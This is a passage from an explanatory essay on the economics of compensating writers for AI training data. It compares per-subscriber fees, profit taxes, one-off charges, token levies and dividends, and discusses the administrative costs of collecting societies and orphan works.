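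A developer with no competitors would respond differently to the fee. Suppose the number of subscribers, in millions, is 30 minus the price in dollars. Without the fee, the developer earns the most by charging $20, which brings in 10 million subscribers and a profit of $100 million a month. With the fee, its best price is $21, so customers pay half of the fee. One million people cancel, and the developer's monthly profit falls to $81 million.

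The fee raises $18 million a month, but it costs the developer $19 million and customers another $9.5 million. The $10.5 million difference between what they lose and what the fee raises is a deadweight loss, meaning that nobody gains it. It arises because some people cancel rather than pay $21, even though they value the subscription at more than the $10 it costs to supply. If the government instead took 18 per cent of the developer's profit, it would raise the same $18 million, and nobody would cancel because the developer's most profitable price would still be $20.

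A one-off charge for past training works like the tax on profit. The developer owes the same amount whatever it charges for subscriptions, so it has no reason to raise its prices, and its shareholders pay. A percentage royalty on future sales is likely to fall mostly on users if competition is strong, as Peukert assumes. So paying for existing writing mostly costs investors and brings little new writing, while paying for new writing may bring more of it at users' expense. Investors would invest less, though, if they expected another one-off charge every few years. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* notes that Bearer-Friend and Polcz acknowledge a similar trade-off in their tax on AI companies' shares, where a higher rate compensates creators better but may drive away private investment.

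Economists generally prefer to tax rent for the same reason. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, applies this reasoning to taxes on robots, computing power and tokens, and to sovereign wealth funds and windfall clauses, which are promises by companies to share extraordinary profits.

The consumption taxes they favour would not fall on inputs to production, such as text. A charge for each page that a developer copies would encourage it to use less text and more chips, even where text did the job better. Tokens can be either consumption, as in a bedtime story that a parent asks for, or an input, as when a company's software uses them to check its own code.

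The paper also considers future AI systems that own resources and reinvest most of what they earn to grow. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing them to deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. The best tax rate depends on how much people prefer money now to money later. If people value a dollar next year at 97 cents today, the government should take 3 per cent of the systems' capital each year, however productive they are. The same reasoning applies to a wealth fund that holds AI shares, because spending more this year leaves less to grow. But the theory is about sharing wealth when human labour matters little, and none of it depends on who wrote the training data.

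A profit tax is easier to escape than a sales levy. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing tokens, notes that multinational companies can move the ownership of digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) concludes that an American token tax on American companies would miss any AI that customers bought from abroad. It finds that a levy on the AI people consume in a country is much harder to avoid, wherever the company has its headquarters. However, a sales levy is more likely than a profit tax to raise the prices customers pay.

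### When the public pays itself

If customers pay most of a levy and every resident gets an equal dividend, much of the money passes from some residents to others. Suppose a levy raises AI prices by an average of $50 a person a year and the government returns $50 to everyone. Somebody who never uses AI gains $50, while a freelance translator whose AI bills rise by $300 loses $250. This moves money from heavy users to light ones, which may be a reasonable aim, but it doesn't make AI companies pay for text.

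Andrew Wilford and Andrew Moylan of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which campaigns for lower taxes, made the same kind of objection to earlier plans for taxing personal data. In *Data Dividend Proposals Would Leave Consumers As the Ones Who Pay* (2021), they argue that people would lose free services in return for a few cents. They also point out that oil companies were already paying royalties when Alaska created its fund, which supporters of a data dividend tend to miss. The fund changed where the money went and cost the companies nothing, whereas a levy on AI would be a new charge that somebody would have to bear.

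Their forecast of a few cents was based on personal data on social networks in 2019, when Facebook's revenue was about $7 a user by one estimate, so it is a poor guide to AI companies today. Their warning about taxes on gross sales is more useful. Suppose a company sells text to a developer for $100, the developer sells access to its model to a software company for $200, and the software company sells a finished product for $300. A 5 per cent tax on each sale would total $30, or 10 per cent of the final price. A company that did all three jobs itself would owe $15. The tax would favour the largest AI companies, which can do everything in-house. Value added tax avoids the problem by letting each seller deduct the tax its suppliers have paid.

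One of the bills they criticised would have put a 5 per cent tax on the gross receipts of every corporation that earned income from New Yorkers' data. They thought the tax could apply to restaurants with loyalty cards. An AI levy would also need a careful definition of which companies owe it, since nearly every software company now sells a product that uses a language model.

### The cost of sending the money

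Peukert based his figure of 10 per cent for administration on the accounts of 19 European collecting societies, which averaged 10.1 per cent. He had identified 163 societies, and the 19 are mostly large ones in western Europe that handle music or photocopying. They have had decades to build lists of members. There are hardly any societies for bloggers or forum users, and a new one would probably cost more to run.

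Finding copyright owners is often the largest expense. About 13 per cent of the books still under copyright in the EU are orphan works, whose owners nobody can identify or trace. In some collections of early twentieth-century newspapers, the share reaches 95 per cent. Tracing the owners and getting permission can cost 20 to 50 times as much as scanning the pages. Getting permission for songs is also becoming harder, because the number of writers and publishers who share the rights to a typical track has tripled in 60 years.

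Paying only for new writing would avoid much of this expense, because the writers are alive and can register when they publish. Peukert suggests that a statutory licence could cover only future works, leaving courts to settle claims over old ones. Software that records where a text came from could then do some of the work that collecting societies do by hand, as YouTube's Content ID does for music.

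Paying for new writing adds another cost because somebody has to check that a person wrote it. A royalty for each new post would encourage people to publish thousands of AI-generated ones, as Raghavan and Schneier feared when they rejected payment by the word. A society that paid the bicycle blogger for next year's posts would have to distinguish a post based on her month of work on a rattling chain from one that a chatbot produced in ten seconds, perhaps using her own earlier advice.
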